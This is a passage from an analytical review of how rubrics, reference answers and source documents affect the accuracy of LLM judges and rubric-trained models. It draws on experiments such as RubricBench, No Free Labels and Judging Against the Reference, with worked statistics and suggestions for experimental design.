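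It is also unclear which author is stronger. OpenAI built o3-mini for step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4o is a larger general model that probably knows more medicine. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write better rubrics, but among their Qwen authors, the 7B model's rubrics did better than the 32B model's and only 0.008 worse than the 72B model's. Anyone running the experiment should rank the authors beforehand on a separate test of the same skill, such as answering the medical questions.

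Changing the rubrics' format moved the score about as much as changing their author. With o3-mini's reference-based rubrics, training on the full rubrics gave 0.372, training on only the criteria labeled essential gave 0.349, and dropping the importance labels gave 0.388. An author that wrote longer rubrics or labeled more items as essential could gain or lose a couple of hundredths for reasons unrelated to the information it had, so the four cells should use the same number of criteria and the same weighting scheme.

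### Whether the physicians' answers tell the author about medicine

Clinicians vetted the reference answers in this experiment, and physicians also wrote the test criteria. A rubric author reading these references learns some medicine, but also something about these clinicians' standard, which would raise the score even for an author that already knew all the medicine. The gain of 0.035 can't be divided between these two effects.

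The physicians' own rubrics state the standard more directly than any reference answer could, yet training on them produced a score of 0.348, slightly below the result for rubrics o3-mini wrote with references. Rubrics GPT-4o wrote from the question alone came within 0.006 of the physicians' score. Perhaps a good author could guess most of the standard. Or perhaps a 7B model can learn only so much from training, so any decent rubric leads to about the same score. Measuring the judge's verdicts directly would avoid the second problem.

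Gunjal and colleagues ran such a test on about 3,000 HealthBench questions. They paired each practitioner-approved answer with a deliberately damaged version and had judges of different sizes score both. Judges chose the right answer most often with reference-based rubrics, less often with reference-free rubrics, and least often with no rubric. However, the approved answer was probably also the reference that the rubric author had read. If so, the rubric describes the answer that the judge is supposed to prefer, and a damaged copy would fail it almost by definition. The metric would then come from the reference, which would inflate the information effect.

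### A literature survey as the reference

*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison for a single rubric author. The benchmark has 21,400 research questions from 75 fields, which gpt-4.1-mini drew from sections of published survey articles. The same model summarised the matching section into a reference answer, then wrote one set of rubric items from the question and this reference and another from the question alone. Each set had four items asking for particular facts or comparisons, two asking for explanation and two asking for a citation.

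The pipeline also makes a hybrid rubric by having the model merge the two sets, remove duplicates, rank the remaining items by importance and keep the top eight. It discards any item that names a paper with no match in Google Scholar. About 61% of the hybrid items came from the survey-based rubrics.

Thirty-one researchers, mostly doctoral students, rated the items. The two sources differed surprisingly little in importance. Across all three kinds of rubric, experts thought that 84 to 86% of the items deserved at least a sentence in a good answer, and that leaving an item out would make the answer worse 69 to 74% of the time. They marked 11% of the items in the reference-free rubrics as vacuous, unclear or wrong, the highest rate of the three, and noted that some asked for papers that do not exist.

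A published rubric is for a question about how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its numerical reasoning. One item requires a particular idea from a 2022 paper by Razeghi and others, which an author must have read or looked up. Another checks whether the answer discusses the correlation between term frequency and numerical reasoning, which nearly repeats the question. Seeing the survey would not help an author write an item like the second.

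A survey is published, so its account of the literature is general knowledge, and a rubric author who was better read or had a search engine could supply the paper's title. By the recoverability test, the information effect here should therefore shrink with stronger rubric authors. Yifei and colleagues used only one rubric author, so they measured only one row of the two-by-two and left this prediction untested. The hybrid's Google Scholar check suggests, though, that a search can remove one important flaw of the reference-free rubrics without anyone consulting the survey.

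Their second test used the rubrics to help judges predict which of two answers experts would prefer. Experts agreed with one another 84% of the time. A judge that compared the answers directly agreed with the experts about 71% of the time, and adding rubrics raised this to about 74%. The hybrid rubrics gave the largest improvement for most judges and were the best of the three kinds in five of the eight fields.

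These figures probably understate the effect of rubrics, because the combined score also includes the judge's direct preference between the two answers. Each answer gets up to four points per rubric item for coverage. It gets four more each time the judge prefers it in one of two direct comparisons, with the order of the answers swapped for the second. With eight rubric items, direct preference supplies up to 8 of the 40 possible points. These points can decide the result when the two answers cover the rubric about equally, which is when a better rubric would have mattered most.

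### Human authors who saw no reference

The people who wrote the rubrics for *RubricBench* saw only the instruction, not a reference answer or the candidate answers. The benchmark tests whether a judge can pick the human-preferred answer in each of 1,147 pairs. Seven models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human-written one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
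|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

The gap of 22 to 28 points can't come from reference answers because there weren't any. It is nearly the same for GPT-4o-mini as for much stronger models, which, taken at face value, suggests that it comes from something models can't work out from the question. The human authors had no extra facts, so the most likely source is the standard they shared with the people who labeled the preferences.

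One of the benchmark's examples fits this reading only in part. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards noticing that the rate is missing and asking for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic on an assumed rate, so the judge favours an answer that guesses 3%. A better author could notice the missing rate just by paying attention, but whether the assistant should ask for it or make a sensible assumption and say so is closer to a matter of taste.

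Two features of the design make the gap hard to interpret. When a model writes its own rubric, the author and the judge change together, so a stronger model's row reflects both a better author and a better judge. The selection of questions probably also widens the gap. The benchmark keeps pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which model judges made at least two reasoning errors, which is why some judges score below 50%, the rate for guessing. Questions that mislead models are likely to mislead them as rubric authors too. I expect a smaller gap on ordinary questions, though the benchmark doesn't measure it.

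*RubricBench* also tested whether more computation could make up for the missing quality. Sampling 32 rubrics per question instead of 4 took GPT-4o-mini from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Extra rounds of revision didn't help either. Human criteria helped much more, with Gemini-3-Flash reaching 75.4% when given two chosen at random and 85.3% when given eight. However, repeated sampling from one model is a poor substitute for a stronger author, so these results are little evidence of what better models would do.

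### Past rubrics for three generations of author

*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports the only one of these experiments that fills all the cells. Three versions of one model family, Qwen3.5-flash, Qwen3.7-flash and Qwen3.8-flash, write the rubrics, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is always the judge. The privileged information is a store of 917 *RubricBench* questions with their human rubrics, and the test uses the other 230 questions. An author therefore sees how people wrote criteria for other questions, which is information about the standard, but nothing about the right answer to the question it is writing a rubric for.

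The author worked from the question alone or with one of three aids: randomly chosen past rubrics, rubrics for similar questions, or RubricDuo, a method from Deng and colleagues. RubricDuo groups past criteria by requirement, such as staying within a budget. It drafts a rubric using the relevant criteria, then revises each criterion in the draft against related examples. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

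| Author | Question alone | Random past rubrics | Similar past rubrics | RubricDuo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 45.5 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 47.1 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 54.9 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

RubricDuo's gain over the question alone falls from 9.5 points with the oldest author to 6.3 and then to 1.0 with the newest, an interaction of −8.5 points. The gain from similar past rubrics also falls, from 5.4 points to 3.6 and then to 0.6. This second comparison matters because RubricDuo also uses extra model calls, which could account for some of its advantage. The newest author seems to already have most of the information in past rubrics that would help it pick the better answer.

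The decline isn't a ceiling effect, because the same judge reached 75.1% with human rubrics written for the test questions, about 20 points above the newest author's best result. The gap between human and reference-free rubrics also shrank as the author improved, from 29.6 points to 28.0 and then 20.2. Because the judge was held fixed, this is some evidence that part of the gap in *RubricBench* comes from the author's skill. The remaining 20 points are unexplained, and the store of past rubrics closed only one of them for the newest author.

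The gain did not shrink when Deng and colleagues measured how well each generated rubric matched the human one. Their score combines the share of human criteria the rubric covered with the share of its own criteria that matched a human one, and RubricDuo improved it by about 6, 5 and 6 points for the three authors. Apparently, a stronger author gets better at finding criteria that separate good answers from bad, but without examples it still can't guess which criteria people will write down. A stronger author can therefore seem to recover the missing information on one metric but not on another. A team that wants the judge to pick better answers should use accuracy, while one that has to reproduce its own graders' checklist needs the matching score.

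The three runs of each condition varied by roughly 1 to 1.5 points, which would give the interaction a standard error of about 1.4. That covers randomness in writing and judging but not in the choice of questions. With 230 questions and accuracy near 50%, each cell has a sampling error of about 3.3 points. If the four cells were independent, the interaction's sampling error would be about 6.6 points. It is probably lower because the cells share questions, but the experiment would be worth repeating on a larger test set.

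### Controls

Besides knowledge of the answer, a reference in the prompt gives the rubric author a sample of good style, a hint about length and something concrete to turn into criteria. A shuffled reference, which is the answer to a different question from the same set, controls for these other benefits. The effect of the privileged information is then the score with the right reference minus the score with the shuffled one.

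Deng and colleagues' random past rubrics are the closest match to this control. On HealthBench, the judge scored the better of two answers higher 40.0% of the time with the question alone, 45.5% with random past rubrics and 52.0% with RubricDuo. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from seeing what HealthBench rubrics look like. The prompt should describe a shuffled reference as an example answer to another question, because a rubric author that mistakes it for the real reference may write criteria for the wrong question. The score would then drop for a reason the control isn't meant to test.

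The experimenter can give the author a plausible but false reference answer and count how often the author adopts it in the rubric. Suppose the reference gives 10 as the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13. An author that can do the arithmetic should notice the error and write 9 into the criterion, so the adoption rate should fall as authors improve. If the false reference instead swaps lymphoma for tuberculosis in the hospital's records, the adoption rate stays high at every level of skill, because both diseases fit the notes and no author can tell which is correct. The adoption rate therefore gives a second measure of recoverability, one that doesn't depend on the judge. Telling the author in every condition that the reference may contain mistakes is a useful precaution, since a capable model may otherwise defer to a reference it could see was wrong.

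A self-written reference tests whether a rubric author benefits merely from working through the question first. The author answers the question, then writes a rubric from its own answer. Any gain comes from this extra step, because the author receives no new information. If a self-written reference does as well as the real one, the author could have worked out what it needed from the real one by itself, and the team can stop paying for it. A reference from a stronger model is a different test because it adds that model's skill.

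None of the four experiments included a wrong reference or a self-written one. When the metric is the judge's accuracy, adding either one requires only another set of rubrics and another round of judging. Deleting the answer from a finished rubric is even easier, and the resulting drop in the judge's accuracy measures how much the judge relied on the answer, wherever the author got it.

If the metric is a trained model's score, repeated runs are the expensive part. At the noise level estimated from the repeated set-ups in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an interaction of 0.010 would be two standard errors from zero only after about eight training runs per cell, or 32 in all. Gunjal and colleagues ran their multiple-choice test ten times per model, but repeating only the test doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Using judge accuracy as the metric allows many more repeats for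 the same money.

Each repeat should start from newly written rubrics, because an author given the same question twice can write noticeably different criteria. The analysis should also use the fact that all four cells share their questions. With $m_{S1,q}$ as the stronger author's result with the reference on question $q$, and the other three cells written the same way, the interaction is

$$\text{Int} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\big(m_{S1,q} - m_{S0,q} - m_{W1,q} + m_{W0,q}\big).$$

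The spread of the $n$ bracketed values gives the standard error directly, and any difficulty shared by every author cancels out. If sorting the values by question type shows that the gain from the reference fades on dosage calculations but persists on questions about a patient's history, the team still has to buy references for the history questions.

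## Choosing between handing the judge an answer and handing it criteria

Once a team knows where its rubric author's advantage comes from, it has to decide how to pass it to the judge. In the remainder problem, the author could give the judge the official answer (9), criteria such as "reduces the exponent with Fermat's little theorem", or the textbook page on the theorem. In the lymphoma case, the judge could get the diagnosis, the three criteria, or the pathologist's report.

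A judge has different amounts of work to do depending on whether it is given an answer, criteria or a source document. With an answer, it has to compare the response to that answer. With criteria, it has to decide whether the response meets each one, and with a source document, it has to find the relevant passage and draw its own conclusion. These options overlap, since the criterion "gives Hodgkin lymphoma as the diagnosis" contains the answer.

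### How closely cheap and expensive judges agree

Lin asked how capable a judge has to be once it has a rubric. Six cheap judges and six expensive ones graded answers to 24 exam questions in eight subjects. The cheap judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. These six configurations had also written the answers. The expensive judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at the same three settings. Each cheap judge graded every answer three times, and each expensive judge graded every answer once.

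No human marker took part, so the main measure is how closely the judges agree with one another. Lin uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance from some judges being more lenient overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, mostly from disagreement about particular answers. A value of 1 means the score does not depend on who grades, and a value of 0 means it depends on the grader and not on the answer.

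The ICC can be low even when judges disagree only a little. Suppose two judges grade three answers and one always gives 0.1 more than the other. If the stricter judge gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.09 between answers and 0.005 between judges, and the ICC is 0.95. If the stricter judge gives 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the judges disagree by the same amount, but the variance between answers is 0.0025 and the ICC falls to 0.33.

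Lin's six questions without published marking criteria behaved like the second case. Their ICC was 0.466, compared with at least 0.94 for the other three groups of six. The judges disagreed on these answers about as much as on those to the questions with detailed guidance, but gave all the answers nearly the same mark.

Over all 24 questions, the six cheap judges had an ICC of 0.922, and the two cheapest alone had 0.913. The two most expensive judges agreed less, with an ICC of 0.813. The expensive judges' scores differed from the cheap panel's average by no more than the cheap judges' scores differed from one another. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 when it wrote its answers at higher effort, while raising a judge's effort changed its average grade by at most 0.006.

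These figures probably overstate the judges' reliability a little. The 144 answers come from 24 questions, so some of the variance between answers comes from some questions being harder than others. Lin also concludes that one judge is enough, because the average ICC was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for panels of six. But this form of the ICC measures the reliability of a single judge, so it should not change with panel size. Averaging two judges' scores would raise reliability from 0.92 to about 0.96, which may or may not justify using a second judge.

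Judges can also agree and all be wrong. Lin checked for this with two extra answer sheets, one empty and one containing the official answers. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses harder controls. Its three judges also grade the official solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that rewards legal style or length would give these two answers undeserved marks.

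### Removing the criteria and then the answer

Lin then removed the rubrics for twelve of the questions and had the six cheap judges regrade the same answers, once with only the official answer and once with only the question.

| What the judge saw besides the question | ICC | Change in average score | Median spread between answers, against the full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, mark levels and official answer | 0.880 | | 100% |
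| Official answer alone | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, while removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous. The last column covers the five questions on which the judges had clearly separated good answers from bad. Without the official answer, a mathematics question kept 108% of its spread and a civics question kept 102%, because a judge could work out the answer. The questions that a judge could check only against the key fell to between 30% and 36%. (If the median of 68% covers the same five questions, just two of them fell that far and one kept about two thirds of its spread.)

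Reasoning effort also began to matter once the judge no longer had the answer key. Luna's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Without the key, a judge has to solve each question itself, and higher effort presumably helps it solve more of them.

Lin never tested criteria without the official answer, so the table doesn't show that criteria are useless. The experiment shows that the official answer is enough for these questions, but criteria alone might have been enough too, especially if they state the facts that earn each mark. Also, the exam board publishes no official answer for three of the twelve questions, which are essays, so removing the answer presumably took nothing further away from them.

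The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and only human markers could determine which.

The estimates are also imprecise. The main study's ICC of 0.922 had a 95% interval of 0.815 to 0.966, so an experiment with half as many questions and one pass per judge would be too small to detect a moderate benefit from the criteria. The expensive judges were not included in this test, so it is unknown how well Claude Opus 5 would have graded without the key. All the questions came from Taiwanese exams and were in Traditional Chinese. The best writer averaged 0.934, which makes it hard to test whether judges can tell two good answers apart.

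### Generous grades without a reference

The rise of 0.074 in Lin's scores fits a wider pattern. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judge models rate single answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong when judged in isolation.

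Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, look for the same fault in three languages. They first test what a judge knows about the task it is grading, then test how its performance changes depending on whether the prompt includes a reference answer and where the answer appears. Testing the judge's knowledge first is a good idea because generosity should matter most on questions the judge can't answer.

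This kind of generosity hides weak answers but doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If every score rises by 0.074, two models keep their order, but some answers that should have failed now reach a pass mark of 0.8. In Lin's experiment the scores also moved closer together, which made the ranking less reliable.

### A weak judge with a good answer

Lin's judges were all fairly capable, and none of the questions had human grades to check against. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used weaker judges and collected human grades. Six models answered 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, and 160 were new questions on business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of answers that got no clear verdict.

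Five of the models then acted as judges with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written or corrected by people. The judge either decided whether one answer was correct (single grading) or picked the more correct of two (pairwise grading). The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the analysts, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

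| Judge | Single: none | Single: own | Single: human | Pairwise: none | Pairwise: own | Pairwise: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

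According to the abstract, a weaker judge with better references agrees with people more than a stronger judge does with model-written ones. This was true in single grading, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. In pairwise grading the order reversed, with Qwen at 0.56 and GPT-4o at 0.64. Each figure has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.07 on either side, so neither gap is large. A safer conclusion is that human references helped every judge in both formats, and usually helped more than switching to a much larger judge.

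The human reference helped mostly on questions that the judge couldn't answer. When GPT-4o graded pairs on questions it had answered correctly, its kappa was 0.78 with its own answer as the reference and 0.86 with the human one. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.14 with its own answer, 0.80 with the human one and 0.28 with no reference, so its own wrong answer probably made its grading worse. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models given a reference could accurately grade answers to questions they had got wrong.

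Krumdick and colleagues also ran two of the controls that the four earlier experiments on rubrics lacked or only approximated. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge had the human reference, 0.50 with a reference taken from another question, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a reference that a person had edited to be wrong. A slightly wrong reference was thus much worse than none, while one from another question gave almost no benefit, which suggests that references help because of their content rather than their style.

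Wrong references are also common. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench references, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3. A judge that follows this reference marks every correct answer wrong.

The analysts saw the human reference while they labeled the answers, so a judge with the same reference had an advantage in matching their labels. The effect is probably small for questions designed to have one clear answer, but it would matter a lot for essays. A team can run the comparison on its own judge using the human labels published with *No Free Labels*, and this is worthwhile because the judges in the table are old.

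### When the judge rejects the answer it received

A reference can help only if the judge accepts it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and a plausible swap replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge's instructions are to mark an answer by whether it matches the reference, so "Jens Lehmann" should pass under the plausible swap.

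Many judges still failed to grade by the reference when it was swapped for a different answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random swaps, and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones. Half of the test answers match the reference and half don't, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2% with random swaps, so it must have accepted the original answer in at least 27% of the cases where the swapped reference contradicted it.

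Lee and colleagues trace the failures to the judge's prior knowledge, meaning the answer it gives without a reference. When they used the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the loss almost disappeared. Questions about fast-changing facts caused less trouble than questions about facts that never change, presumably because the judge has less firm knowledge of fast-changing facts.

The remedies tested only partly worked. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points with the standard prompt and 34.1 with firmer instructions to follow the reference. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss for plausible swaps. Changing the model helped more. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the tests. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ with random swaps, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

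This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges mostly followed wrong references and marked correct answers wrong as a result. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how confident the judge is. The finance references contained subtle errors on hard questions, and a weak judge has little basis for rejecting them. A reference that names a non-footballer as the best goalkeeper is easy to reject. Rejecting it would often be sensible outside an experiment, where a strange reference usually means a data error.

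This is mostly good news for the hospital's grading pipeline. The notes fit both diseases, so a judge has little reason to reject the biopsy result. A judge is most likely to reject a reference answer that contradicts something widely known, such as one that corrects a common textbook error. A strong author is most useful on such questions, but a weak judge may discard the correction.

Lee and colleagues tested only short factual questions and whole reference answers, so they did not show whether criteria have the same problem. Criteria might help, because the judge can apply a requirement like "gives the area as 3" without accepting that the area is 3. But the judge must still pass an answer that it would otherwise call wrong. A team can easily test this by putting the swapped answer into the criteria and counting how often the judge applies them as written.

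### When the judge needs the source

A reference answer works less well when many answers would be good. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in news summaries under four conditions, and later ran a similar comparison on questions with a single correct answer. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
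|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the source | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| The source material | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the summaries, giving the judge a correct reference written by a person was no better than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had the article alone and 70% when it had both.

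The likely reason is that a summary leaves things out. Suppose an article about a factory fire gives the cause, the damage and the number of firefighters, but the reference summary omits the number of firefighters. A correct summary that includes this number then contains a claim that the reference doesn't support. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this explanation.

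The reference helped more than the source did on the single-answer questions, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. The share of wrong answers the judge caught is a fairer measure, and it rose only from 0.850 with the source to 0.882 with the reference. The summary result comes from one collection of news articles and one judge, but it held up in three runs. The single-answer comparison also held up in three runs, but Kumar and colleagues added it after their planned experiments and call it exploratory.

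Giving the judge a source helped only when it was the right one. On questions that a system answered from retrieved passages, the correct passages reduced the judge's false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, while passages for a different question raised them to 20.9. The judge did not need the whole source. In an experiment that gave it only the three sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, it found 98% of the errors it had found with the whole text, although false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

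Kumar and colleagues also varied whether the judge received the source and a list of what counts as an error, which works like a set of general criteria. In 166 answers, the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, 0.322 of all errors. The list accounted for the largest drop in false alarms, 3.59 per error-free answer. The two were therefore complements, at least here, because the source let the judge find errors and the criteria kept it from flagging things that don't matter. Kumar and colleagues chose this analysis afterwards because the version they had committed to in advance failed.

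Giving the judge more source material doesn't always help. On summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and asking the judge to restate the source first lowered it to 0.665. On translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 points when it saw the original text. The researchers used another model to match many of the judge's complaints to the marked errors, and no person checked the matches. The table's news-summary comparisons depend on that matching, but its comparisons for single-answer questions don't.

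The lack of criteria does more damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints, and it can make a judge worse than no judge. In one experiment, models had to meet requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The judge saw the user's request with these requirements removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. When the models revised their answers on that judge's advice, the share of requirements they met fell by 8 points. When they revised without advice, it rose by about 6 points.

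### What these results say about the author

The four experiments mostly varied the judge or what it saw, so they provide less evidence about rubric authors than their results may suggest. The fall in Lin's ICC from 0.888 to 0.628 measures the value of the exam board's information, since a cheaper model than GPT-5.6 Sol might have copied the official answers just as well. To measure Sol's skill, Lin would need to grade with an answer key that Sol wrote from the questions alone.

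Krumdick and colleagues came closest to varying the author, because they gave the same judge references written by itself and by people. Their human experts had no private information, so their advantage was skill and care; each new question and its reference took about an hour to create. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the correct ones, the judge reached a kappa of 0.61 with these references and 0.69 with the human ones, a difference within the noise. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, an expert's main contribution was therefore to confirm the answer, which takes less work than writing it but still requires expertise.

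Kumar and colleagues had no rubric author, but their news experiment shows how one can lose information. An author who reads the article and passes on a single good summary discards facts that the judge needs, and by the data-processing inequality the judge can't recover them from the summary. An author who selects the relevant sentences for each criterion loses much less. The swapped references of Lee and colleagues show a different limit, which is that the judge may not use what the author knows even when the author is right.

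### A rule for choosing

Whether to give the judge an answer or criteria depends on how many different answers deserve full marks and on what the judge must look at to tell a good answer from a bad one.

If a question has one correct answer, the judge should get that answer once someone has verified it. Criteria are worth adding for partial credit, as in the remainder problem, where a student who reduces the exponent correctly but makes a mistake in the last division deserves some credit. Lin's results suggest that leaving criteria out makes little difference. A weak judge is usually adequate, but a stronger judge or one that reasons first is safer when the answer contradicts common knowledge.

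If many answers are acceptable and a document settles whether each claim is true, the judge should get the document, or the passages closest to each claim, along with criteria for what counts as an error. The judge should not get a sample answer as evidence, but the rubric author can still read one. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on o3-mini's rubrics produced a better model when o3-mini had read a sample answer before writing them.

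If many answers are acceptable and no document settles the matter, as with an essay or a research plan, a team can only give the judge criteria. The evidence that criteria help is weaker here, since Lin's judges couldn't separate the essays even with detailed criteria. Before relying on the judge's scores, a team should compare a sample of them with human marks.

A single rubric can use all three. For the lymphoma patient, the judge can check the diagnosis against the biopsy result, the cited evidence against the doctors' notes, and the treatment plan against a specialist's criteria. A team that isn't sure which parts matter can repeat Lin's test on a hundred answers it has already graded, adding the condition Lin left out, so that the judge is tested with the criteria alone, the official answer alone, both, and neither. If the judge does as well with the criteria alone as with both, the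 author doesn't need to give it the official answer.

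## Replacing the expert's answer with a model's answer or with training

In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, an expert spent about an hour on each new question and its reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had DeepSeek-V3 write 60,000 reference answers for about $40. A team that can't pay experts at that scale can have a strong model write the references. It can also train a rubric author on questions that have references and then use it on questions that don't. In both cases an auditor should check whether the pipeline has turned information into capability, meaning that it still grades well without the reference.

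### References from a stronger model

Shi and colleagues used eleven open models, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. The judges had to pick the better answer in each of 1,385 pairs from five datasets with human preference labels, covering instruction following, conversation and summarisation. GPT-4o, which is more capable than any of the eleven, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with an interval of about ±1.5 points for each figure.

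| Prompt | No reference | Judge's own reference | GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| New prompt | 73.7 | not tested | 79.1 |

The main result is the 5.4-point gain in the bottom row. The older prompt shows the judge a reference but gives little guidance on how to use it. The new prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. With the same GPT-4o references, switching to the new prompt raised accuracy by 5.1 points. Under the older prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Without a reference, the new prompt was just 1.4 points better than the older one, so the instructions and the reference mostly help in combination.

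The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much the reference author's strength matters. Measuring that would require the untested combination, in which each judge uses its own reference under the new prompt. The closest evidence is a smaller test with two judges and weaker reference authors. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% with no reference, 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B (a model of the same size), 72.6% with references from the somewhat larger Mistral-Nemo-12B and 73.5% with GPT-4o's. Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2%, 83.4%, 85.0% and 85.6% in the same order. The small judge got most of the gain from GPT-4o's references with either weaker author's. The large judge gained almost nothing from Tulu-2-7B's references, but it gained 1.8 points from Mistral-Nemo-12B's, compared with 2.4 from GPT-4o's, even though Mistral-Nemo-12B is far smaller than the judge. (The paper's text gives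 the large judge's score without a reference as 80.3%, which matches its score on one of the datasets alone.) Single-judge figures are uncertain by about 2 points, so this pattern is only suggestive.

The headline gain also depends on the averaging method. The paper's separate results for the eleven judges average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with one, a gain of 4.2 points.

Weak judges gained most in those separate results. Under the new prompt, GPT-4o's references raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.4%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o went from 86.8% to 87.6% with its own references. By the recoverability test, such references should stop helping once the judge is as capable as their author, and they nearly did. Part of the decline in gains may be a ceiling effect, though, since human annotators agreed only 81% of the time on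 one of the datasets.

Judges can also get part of this benefit on their own. When the eleven judges wrote both their own reference and a list of things to look for, they reached 74.6%, slightly more than with GPT-4o's references under the older prompt.

An expert can still improve a strong model's references. On a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive, a researcher rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references from the instructions alone, without seeing the answers. Accuracy under the new prompt rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points, or five or six pairs, for all four judges. The 23 came from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its own score could hardly fall. The improvement came from skill and care, as it did with the experts of Krumdick and colleagues.

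The new prompt's rule against extra material probably helps on these datasets, where padding is often a sign of the worse answer, but it should be used with caution. In the news summaries of Kumar and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged correct sentences that the reference had left out.

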